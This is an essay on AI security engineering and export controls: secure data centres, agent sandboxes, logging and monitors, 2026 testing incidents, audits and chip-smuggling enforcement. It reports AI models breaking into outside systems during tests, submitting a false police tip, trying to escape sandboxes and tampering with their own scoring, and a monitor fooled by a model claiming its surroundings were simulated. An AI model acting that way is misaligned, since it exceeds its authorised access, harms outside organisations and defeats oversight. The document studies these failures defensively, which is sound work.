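Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how hardware firewalls on graphics chips keep out the host operating system and the cloud company's staff. Not every AI chip has this protection built in, so Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) also describe, in their paper on confidential inference, a bridge that connects the main processor's protected region to an ordinary AI chip. Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, at security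 levels SL4 and SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues want stronger protection than the chips of early 2026 could provide. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection may get at the AI chip too. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. Staff at a cloud company can have the physical access needed for such an attack, and a state can get it by recruiting one of them.

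A chip that runs only approved operations can still leak the model's weights if a hostile server calls those operations in the wrong order. For example, multiplying the weights by a table of inputs is an approved operation in any neural network. If the table is all zeros except for ones along the diagonal, the result is the weights, and an approved export step could then send them out. One remedy is firmware that permits only certain sequences of operations, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. The other is to merge many operations into a single program and verify that it leaks nothing. The second needs no help from the chip maker but makes more work for the company's own engineers.

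Firmware and hardware security engineers at chip companies are best placed to close these gaps, and there are so few suppliers that buyers have little leverage over them. The suppliers' progress is uneven. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin generation brings encryption to a whole rack of chips, while Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. This matters to Anthropic because it runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and a thief can target the least protected ones. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips.

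### RAND's design for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility that avoids several of these problems because it is used only for inference, which means running an already trained model. RAND presents it as an SL5 design that engineers could build today with proven technology.

First, the designers divide the facility into partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. For instance, a partition that handles incoming questions does not need to read the weights.

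Next, they connect partitions with data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. An optical diode can consist of a transmitter at one end of a fibre and a receiver at the other, with no hardware for sending anything back, so no software attack can reverse it. An inference service has to receive requests and return answers, so it needs a path in each direction, and engineers have to control what leaves on the outward one.

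The RAND design does this with formally verified protocols. In formal verification, engineers write down mathematically what a component must do and prove that it does so for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only some inputs. They might prove that a gate forwards only messages of a fixed format and length, at no more than a set rate. Such proofs are practical only for small components, which is one reason RAND wants every part stripped to the features it needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

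Suppose the gate has a proven rate limit of one 4,000-character answer per second, and an attacker fills every answer with stolen weights. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 16 years, or four years if the attacker first compressed it to a quarter of the size. The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and it does not cover radio leakage, a tampered chip or a guard who carries out a drive.

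*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how designers arrive at choices like these. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young listed the steps in running an AI data centre, removed every step and feature they could, and then worked out what limits to place on the rest. The resulting site tolerates delays, runs fixed software, has no networking, accepts few physical inputs and keeps almost nobody on the premises. They compare it to a factory. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

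This design suits training poorly because researchers change training code all the time. Guo and Tomlinson also report that hardware in big AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, which would be hard to handle with hardly any staff. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity and fixed software rule out most other customers. A secure inference site also protects the weights only after they arrive, so a state that wants the model could attack the place where the company trained it.

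### The state of standards

Facility managers have no settled standard for building against this threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a gap analysis, found that the common security standards suit ordinary data centres well but were not designed for AI training. Conventional defences inspect traffic as it enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster flows between chips, at volumes that existing tools may be unable to inspect. The standards also give too little guidance on protecting "checkpoints", the copies of a model that engineers save during a training run.

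NIST published a first draft on the subject, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. In it, Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and compare each with its counterpart in a scientific supercomputer. They rank attacks on firmware among the most serious threats. Most servers contain a small management controller that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the machine remotely. It works beneath the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can keep access even after the system is completely reinstalled. The suggested remedies include a hardware component that checks each program before it runs, confidential computing, and human approval for critical actions.

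The draft is a groundwork document, and companies may ignore it. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres lack established standards and best practices. They also leave out buildings, power, cooling, supply chains and staff, which a separate NIST effort will cover. Those are large omissions if the attacker is a state. IFP, a think tank, reports a test in which AI models tried to disrupt a simulated power plant by taking over the controls of its cooling tower. In May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Data centres rely on similar control systems for cooling.

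More standards are on the way. At a NIST (2026) workshop in July, speakers presented the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a version of the intelligence agencies' building rules adapted to AI data centres. They and the session chairs came from chip and server makers, cloud companies, supercomputing centres and the defence department. Writing standards suits engineers who have run such systems and can tell which requirements an operator would quietly work around. Few laws yet require anyone to follow these standards, although from 1 January 2027 Illinois will require large AI developers to protect their weights (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*).

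### What it costs and what it buys

Nobody has publicly shown that an SL5 facility can withstand a state attack. The Task Force's standard is a preliminary draft, and RAND is still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping. Governments have used many of the parts for years, including shielded rooms, data diodes and paired encryption devices. But only argument supports the claim that these parts, combined with thousands of AI chips, would stop an attack by 1,000 experts with $1 billion.

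The drawbacks are easier to predict, though there is no good public estimate of their total size. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance with confidential computing at 98% of normal, but that is a vendor's figure and leaves out the effects of other security measures. Researchers who must work in windowless rooms, get each program signed before it accesses the weights and keep each weight enclave in one building will lose far more than 2% of their speed.

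A company worried about losing its lead may refuse protection in a close race that it would accept if it were further ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is six months ahead of a rival state, a theft would wipe out the lead, and SL5 would cut the chance of theft over the next year from 50% to 20%. SL5 would then save an expected 1.8 months of lead. If it also slowed research by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months over the year, so SL5 would still be worth adopting. With a lead of only three months, the expected saving would drop to 0.9 months, and the company would do better without SL5.

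Theft threatens the company's lead, but others could also use the stolen model to do harm, most of which would fall on the rest of society. Slower research may also be good for society, unless it lets a less careful developer get ahead. Thiergart and colleagues add that most defences against spies would also hinder an AI model trying to copy itself out of the data centre, although this draft contains no measures designed specifically for that.

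For this reason, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the US government to treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility rather than leave it to business judgement. Data centres wait years for a connection to the electricity grid, and in spring 2026 IFP suggested that regulators could offer a faster one to those that can cut their power use on request and meet security conditions. IFP's conditions cover only systems that affect the grid, which is far short of SL5, but regulators could offer the same incentive for stronger security.

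The Task Force's case for acting early doesn't depend on SL5 being worth its full cost. A company can put shielding into the plans for one new building and ask its chip supplier for better isolation without yet making its researchers work under the strictest rules. RAND's design offers a way to learn more by building one small inference site and inviting a government's hackers to spend a year attacking it.

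## Engineering the tests, permissions and records for AI systems

A guarded building keeps strangers away from a model, but the people inside still use it, often as an agent. Software lets the model take actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, and feeds it the results until the task is done. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In an assessment published that September, Anthropic wrote that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

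Building and checking such environments is ordinary software and infrastructure work, and so is most of the related work, including setting permissions, logging activity, setting up alerts and responding when something goes wrong. Engineers at banks and web companies do these jobs for human users and conventional programs. An AI agent is harder to manage than either because it may try many ways to finish a task.

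### One task, from request to stored log

Suppose an employee asks an agent to replace an outdated component in a program and check that the program still works. The harness, the software that runs the agent, gives the task a number, records who requested it and which version of the model will do it, and sends the model its instructions. Errors at this stage can mislead the model for the rest of the task. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write such boundaries as instructions, not as claims about the environment. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies even if the network is set up wrongly.

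The harness then starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the program and little else. A container, the lightest common kind, shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on, so a flaw in that core can let a program out. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is harder to escape, but takes more memory and starts more slowly. Either kind limits the damage unless it has an unknown flaw or someone has left a connection open. Engineers can catch an open connection by having the harness try to reach an outside address before every run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

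The agent needs a key to fetch the code. An engineer can issue one that gives access to a single project, expires after two hours and allows the agent to propose a change but not install it. If the agent uses the employee's own key instead, it can do whatever the employee can. Narrow permissions stop an agent from acting outside its job, but they don't prevent harm done with access that the job requires, such as putting a flaw in the component it is allowed to edit.

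The harness can check each action the model proposes before carrying it out. Fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting records, cover the clear cases. For behaviour that is harder to define, engineers use a classifier, a program trained to sort actions into acceptable and suspicious. Anthropic's newest classifier blocks a flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such checks can miss a harmful series of steps if each step looks harmless. If they are too strict, they interrupt so much legitimate work that employees ask for exemptions.

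The harness also writes every action and result to a log. It should keep the log outside the sandbox, in storage that accepts additions but no edits, so the agent can't change its own record. A log of the model's words may still omit much of what happened, because a script the agent started could contact fifty websites and take up only one line of the transcript. Engineers therefore record network traffic separately and match the two records by task number.

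When the task ends, the harness cancels the key, deletes the sandbox and stores the log. Another program may later check the log for problems that the live checks missed. This review comes too late to prevent the action, but it can reveal a pattern across thousands of tasks. If the review finds harm, incident responders stop similar tasks, search for other cases and tell the people affected. They can only do this if someone kept the right records months earlier.

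### Inspect and other shared software

Organisations can use existing software for some of this work. In May 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), released Inspect, a free and open-source framework for testing language models. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that runs the model on them, and a "scorer" that grades the results. The solver can give the model tools such as a command line, and Inspect can run the model's commands in a sandbox. Inspect also logs each run so that researchers can read it step by step.

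A test written in Inspect can run on many companies' models, which makes results easier to compare and repeat. Inspect's code is public, so an engineer can improve it without working at AISI or a frontier AI company. Everyone who installs an update gets its repairs to the sandbox or the log, but also any bugs it introduces.

Test software can't decide whether a test is safe to run. AISI deliberately gave models internet access in some of its security tests in 2026. It kept records of the tests and, by reading them, found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 runs. Digital Trends reports that 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

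### What the monitors missed

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and reported three incidents on 30 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves.

That search had missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Reading those at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 77 years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

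Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If a reviewer sampled 5% of runs (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the seven would be only 30%. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live alert could have stopped it hours before it ended.

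Anthropic later tested how several monitors would have handled the three incidents it had first reported.

| Monitor | When it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for tests | Before each action | Catches such behaviour reliably |
| Security classifiers supplied with the public model Fable 5 | While the model works | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifier for autonomous work in Claude Code, a programming tool | Before each action | Would have blocked two of three |
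| New monitor that reads the model's written reasoning | After the task | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

These results are encouraging, but engineers built the newest monitors after learning what had gone wrong, and the next incident may look different. The failure in the last row matters most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and reported that nobody was being harmed. A monitor that also received independent network records, which a data engineer could supply, might have done better.

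Human reviewers also missed problems. Automated checks flagged faulty training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### When a software bug changes a model's behaviour

A faulty practice task wastes computing time, and if a model can get full marks by fooling the scoring program, training also rewards it for cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults such as broken scoring or wrong settings. It put the flagged tasks back into use only after repair.

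Anthropic also tested what happens without such repairs. It trained a model on 80 real environments where previous models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment used a deliberately bad mix of tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much harm a few faulty ones do. But it is fairly direct evidence that careful software maintenance can affect how a model behaves, which is usually the subject of safety research.

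During the same clean-up, Anthropic found that wrong settings had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which monitors depend on seeing. An engineer could prevent such an error by making the training software reject the wrong setting, which requires no theory of how models form aims.

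### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic judged that the known cases had done minimal harm and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

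On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model used a form to submit a tip suggesting that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators, and the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

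CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic took more than two months of that time to discover what had happened, according to Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The company found the October cases in a review of past activity, so it had evidently kept records that nobody had examined for this kind of behaviour.

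A simple rule against agents submitting forms on outside websites not named in their task could have prevented the tip. Engineers could also have given the model saved copies of web pages to practise on. Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor its agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

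This protects outsiders, but it makes some tests less informative. Web search and computer use are among the skills a company most needs to test, and models may behave differently on an imitation website than on a real one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and the company was unsure how far the results applied to the real world. Engineers who can build convincing copies of websites, with working forms and logins, would make offline tests more useful.

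Outsiders have little basis for judging whether 81 days is unusually slow. The Institute for Security and Technology, the parent organisation of the SL5 Task Force, raised monitoring and disclosure standards as open questions in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

### METR's review of the risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR published its review of the report on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models' aims.

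METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi notes that even the public version includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

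If METR is right, better monitoring would have reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly in July 2026, because the risk was already low for another reason. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so a company that wants to keep calling the risk low will need either good evidence about its models' aims or safeguards that work even when those aims are bad. Engineers can build the safeguards, and safety researchers can use the logs to study the models' aims. The work is therefore more valuable for future models than for the ones METR reviewed, but it takes long enough that it needs to start before those models arrive.

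Some of this work can be done quickly if managers want it to be. Starting in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. They cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Evidently a good general engineer can do a lot of this work without years of retraining. Companies can often find such people among their own staff, so an outsider may add most with experience that product engineers lack, such as building sandboxes that resist attack or investigating break-ins.

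### Auditing from outside

METR learned about the weaker monitoring from non-public material that Anthropic gave it. Reviews like this are a growing source of technical jobs at organisations that don't build frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission to question employees, who may share confidential information.

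An auditor with an engineering background can check things that can't be learned from a policy document. They might pick finished tasks at random and ask for the complete logs, or try to open a forbidden connection from inside a sandbox. They could plant a transcript of known bad behaviour and measure how long the alert takes. They could also trace old alerts to see who closed them and why, which would have exposed the reviewers who dismissed real faults.

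There is some evidence that companies respond to outside reviews. In the spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. However, a better-argued report would not by itself make the company safer.

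Demand for auditors may soon rise sharply. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for it. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Missing the deadline carries no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

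*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews, so companies are to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what they should measure. Each company also picks its own auditor, who may be reluctant to offend a client. Engineers considering these jobs should ask whether they will see raw logs, whether they may publish an unwelcome finding, and who can end the contract.

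### False comfort

Monitoring could make matters worse if it leads a company to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a company believes that its monitors stop 95% of harmful actions. It could run 20 times as many agents as it did without monitors and expect no more harm. If the monitors actually stop only 80%, the company ends up with four times as much harm as before. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic did restart its paused security tests once it had new monitors in place.

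The events of 2026 also include examples of misplaced confidence. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its first report was too reassuring, describing the break-ins as closer to operational failures. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

However, companies used agents widely before they had good monitoring. Anthropic says that its internal use of agents had outgrown its access controls and monitoring by April. Holding back on monitoring would probably not have stopped companies from using those agents, and without records nobody could have corrected the first report. The objection is stronger for an agent that a company would not run without monitoring, such as one with control over its own training. It is also part of the wider case against working at a frontier AI company.

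Engineers can reduce the danger by measuring how much the monitors miss. They can plant known cases of bad behaviour among real transcripts, report the share the monitors miss, and agree with managers beforehand what share should halt the work. It also helps if agents stop automatically when their monitor breaks. When Anthropic resumed most of its training in August, it kept some high-risk environments switched off until staff could review them by hand, and others until engineers had a better classifier.

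## Enforcing export controls on AI chips

Testing, monitoring and secure buildings slow a company down, and a company that expects a rival to overtake it is less willing to accept the delay. Export controls could help by slowing the rival. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China. Engineers help decide which chips need a licence, find out where the chips went and prove that someone broke the law.

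### From fewer chips to lower risk

A Chinese company short of chips has to train smaller models, train them less often or serve fewer users. That keeps American companies further ahead, and they could use some of the extra time to test a model for longer or finish securing it. Chips that China can't buy elsewhere also give Washington something to offer in later talks on limiting AI.

The second step is the weakest, because export controls don't oblige any American company to use its lead to be more cautious. The government gives other reasons for the controls, which are reasons to have a lead and keep it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, cites the danger that foreign states will use AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation. An earlier rule, in the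 Federal Register (2026) for 15 January, refers to the benefits of American leadership in AI.

### How a control works

To decide which chips to control, the bureau rates them by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

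Setting the technical limits in an export rule takes someone who knows how companies use the chips. Nvidia got round the 2022 rule by lowering the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's total processing performance but faster memory. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a trained model, so a limit on processing alone left another gap.

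The exporter of a listed chip applies for a licence, and the bureau's engineers check whether the chip is what the exporter claims and whether the order makes sense for the buyer. In a case in Tampa, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, bought processors bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes this case and four others.

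Once the goods are in transit, customs officers see boxes and paperwork. Prosecutors in Houston allege that an American warehouse replaced the Nvidia markings on goods with the name of a brand that doesn't exist. An engineer can recognise an AI server from its connectors, cooling and power supply, even when it is mislabelled. Data specialists can look for new companies that suddenly order far more hardware than they have room for.

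After delivery, officials may do an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether the chips are still there. They can quickly read the serial numbers on the cases, but a buyer could easily fool this check. A hardware engineer would switch on some of the machines and read the chips' IDs electronically. The Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, would reduce the need for such visits.

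Investigators work backwards from a suspicion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's recent chips would draw roughly 50 megawatts, so a data centre engineer could test an innocent explanation for the gap by asking which building has that much spare power and cooling.

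Prosecutors have to show in court that the goods were of a kind that needed a licence, so an engineer has to document exactly what each chip can do. The evidence also has to withstand legal challenges. The five cases that EconoTimes reviewed involve 14 defendants and have produced several guilty pleas, but a judge excluded key evidence in one case.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case so far centers on a failed inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. The servers went to a front company that could not store or use so many, and brokers sent most of them on to China.

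Prosecutors allege that the conspirators fooled inspectors with dummy servers. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 machines at the buyer's site, but according to the indictment, these were non-working units and the real servers were already gone. The indictment also describes a December 2025 recording of a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the inspecting officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

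Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export rules and to obstruct justice. The rest of the case is still unproven. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. He is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, a former manager in Taiwan, is still at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, which has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though they imply that more than half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

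If the account of the inspections is accurate, the company and the government both relied on counting server cases and reading stickers. Switching on a single server would have revealed that the hall was full of dummies. The case also shows how slow enforcement is. Nearly two and a half years passed between the alleged start and the charges, long enough for Nvidia to release a new generation of chips, and a conviction won't recover the servers.

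Chip manufacturers' assurances have been a poor guide to whether their chips are being smuggled. For years Nvidia maintained that nobody was smuggling its best chips into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, after learning that Megaspeed did not want some of its chips examined. Two days before the hearing, he had written to House investigators that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips. At the hearing he said only that he did not believe at the time that it had, as Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*.

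### How many chips got through

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and roughly 3% of the world's, comparable to what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's compute would be smuggled. The estimate covers only chips physically taken into China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

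Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips separately at each point. It then combined the estimates, giving more weight to the one based on chips leaving the supply chain.

| Method | What it starts from | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Alleged cases of chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
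| Resale | Sellers in China's grey market and how much each sells | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | A weighted blend of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

For the diversion method, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from two cases that no court has fully decided. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

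The estimated total depends most on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI estimates that authorities and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of about 25%. If the 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really did arrive, the true total is under 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI chose its median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. This is a reasonable approach, but it doesn't measure how much chip smuggling is detected.

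The resale method depends less on the police but heavily on reporters. In 2024, journalists found 70 to 100 sellers, some offering dozens of chips and others thousands. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Both numbers are very uncertain, so multiplying them gives an estimate with a long upper tail.

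Other estimates are lower but overlap. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk's builds on the think tank's, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method for its resale estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled, from a median of about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Enforcement was therefore missing a large number of chips just as they became more valuable. These estimates don't measure how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges, and they usually come without its support, so even poorly enforced controls put buyers at a disadvantage.

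### The bureau's capacity

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) requests an increase in enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million, which would take the unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. The 25 officials now abroad watch for diversion of every kind of controlled technology, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so they can't spend much time on any one data center.

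Kessler also asked for $11.7 million and 38 positions in the licensing unit for engineers and technical experts. Their assessments would be the basis for enforcement actions. The plan adds only about one technical post for every ten new enforcement posts, but one engineer who can quickly determine whether a server falls under the rules may keep several investigators from waiting.

Congress had not funded the expansion by early December. The fiscal year began in October under a stopgap law, and such laws normally hold agencies near the previous year's spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill from November, would give the whole bureau $414 million without specifying a sum for enforcement. If the enforcement unit received everything Kessler asked for, about $113 million would remain for licensing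 and the bureau's other work.

Kessler cites as evidence of progress the rise in the bureau's penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Larger penalties may deter companies with assets in the United States, but the increase is weak evidence of progress against brokers who can close one shell company and open another.

The bureau's critics think money is only part of the problem. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Kessler that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, even though the bureau processed 20% fewer applications than its 2019 to 2023 average. She wrote that the bureau had made no additions since October 2025 to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence, compared with 465 in 2023. The Commerce Department as a whole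 had lost about a fifth of its staff, and Warren asked how many had left the bureau.

Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but the figures on applications come from the bureau's own annual reports and from press coverage. The letter also cites reports that Kessler personally held up applications to review the paperwork, and that officials refused to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. If those reports are right, new engineers would speed up the technical assessments, but applications would still wait for Kessler's review. Someone considering a job at the bureau should ask former staff which step is slowest.

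### Looser and tighter rules in 2026

A policy change can outweigh a lot of enforcement. In January 2026 the bureau stopped refusing licences by default for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began to consider each application on its merits. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20.

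An exporter may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to American users. The buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment to confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections. This testing creates work for test engineers outside government and Nvidia.

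The cap on volume is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, exporters could send up to 500,000 to China, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2025. Whether Chinese companies will get that many also depends on the Chinese government, which restricted imports of the H20 after the US government allowed them again in July 2025.

The November rule, by contrast, tightened controls. Until then, Chinese companies could usually rent chips abroad that they couldn't lawfully import. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the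 threshold as 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that files reports. This should close the route that smugglers allegedly used in several of the prosecutions, where the papers looked valid because the first destination needed no licence.

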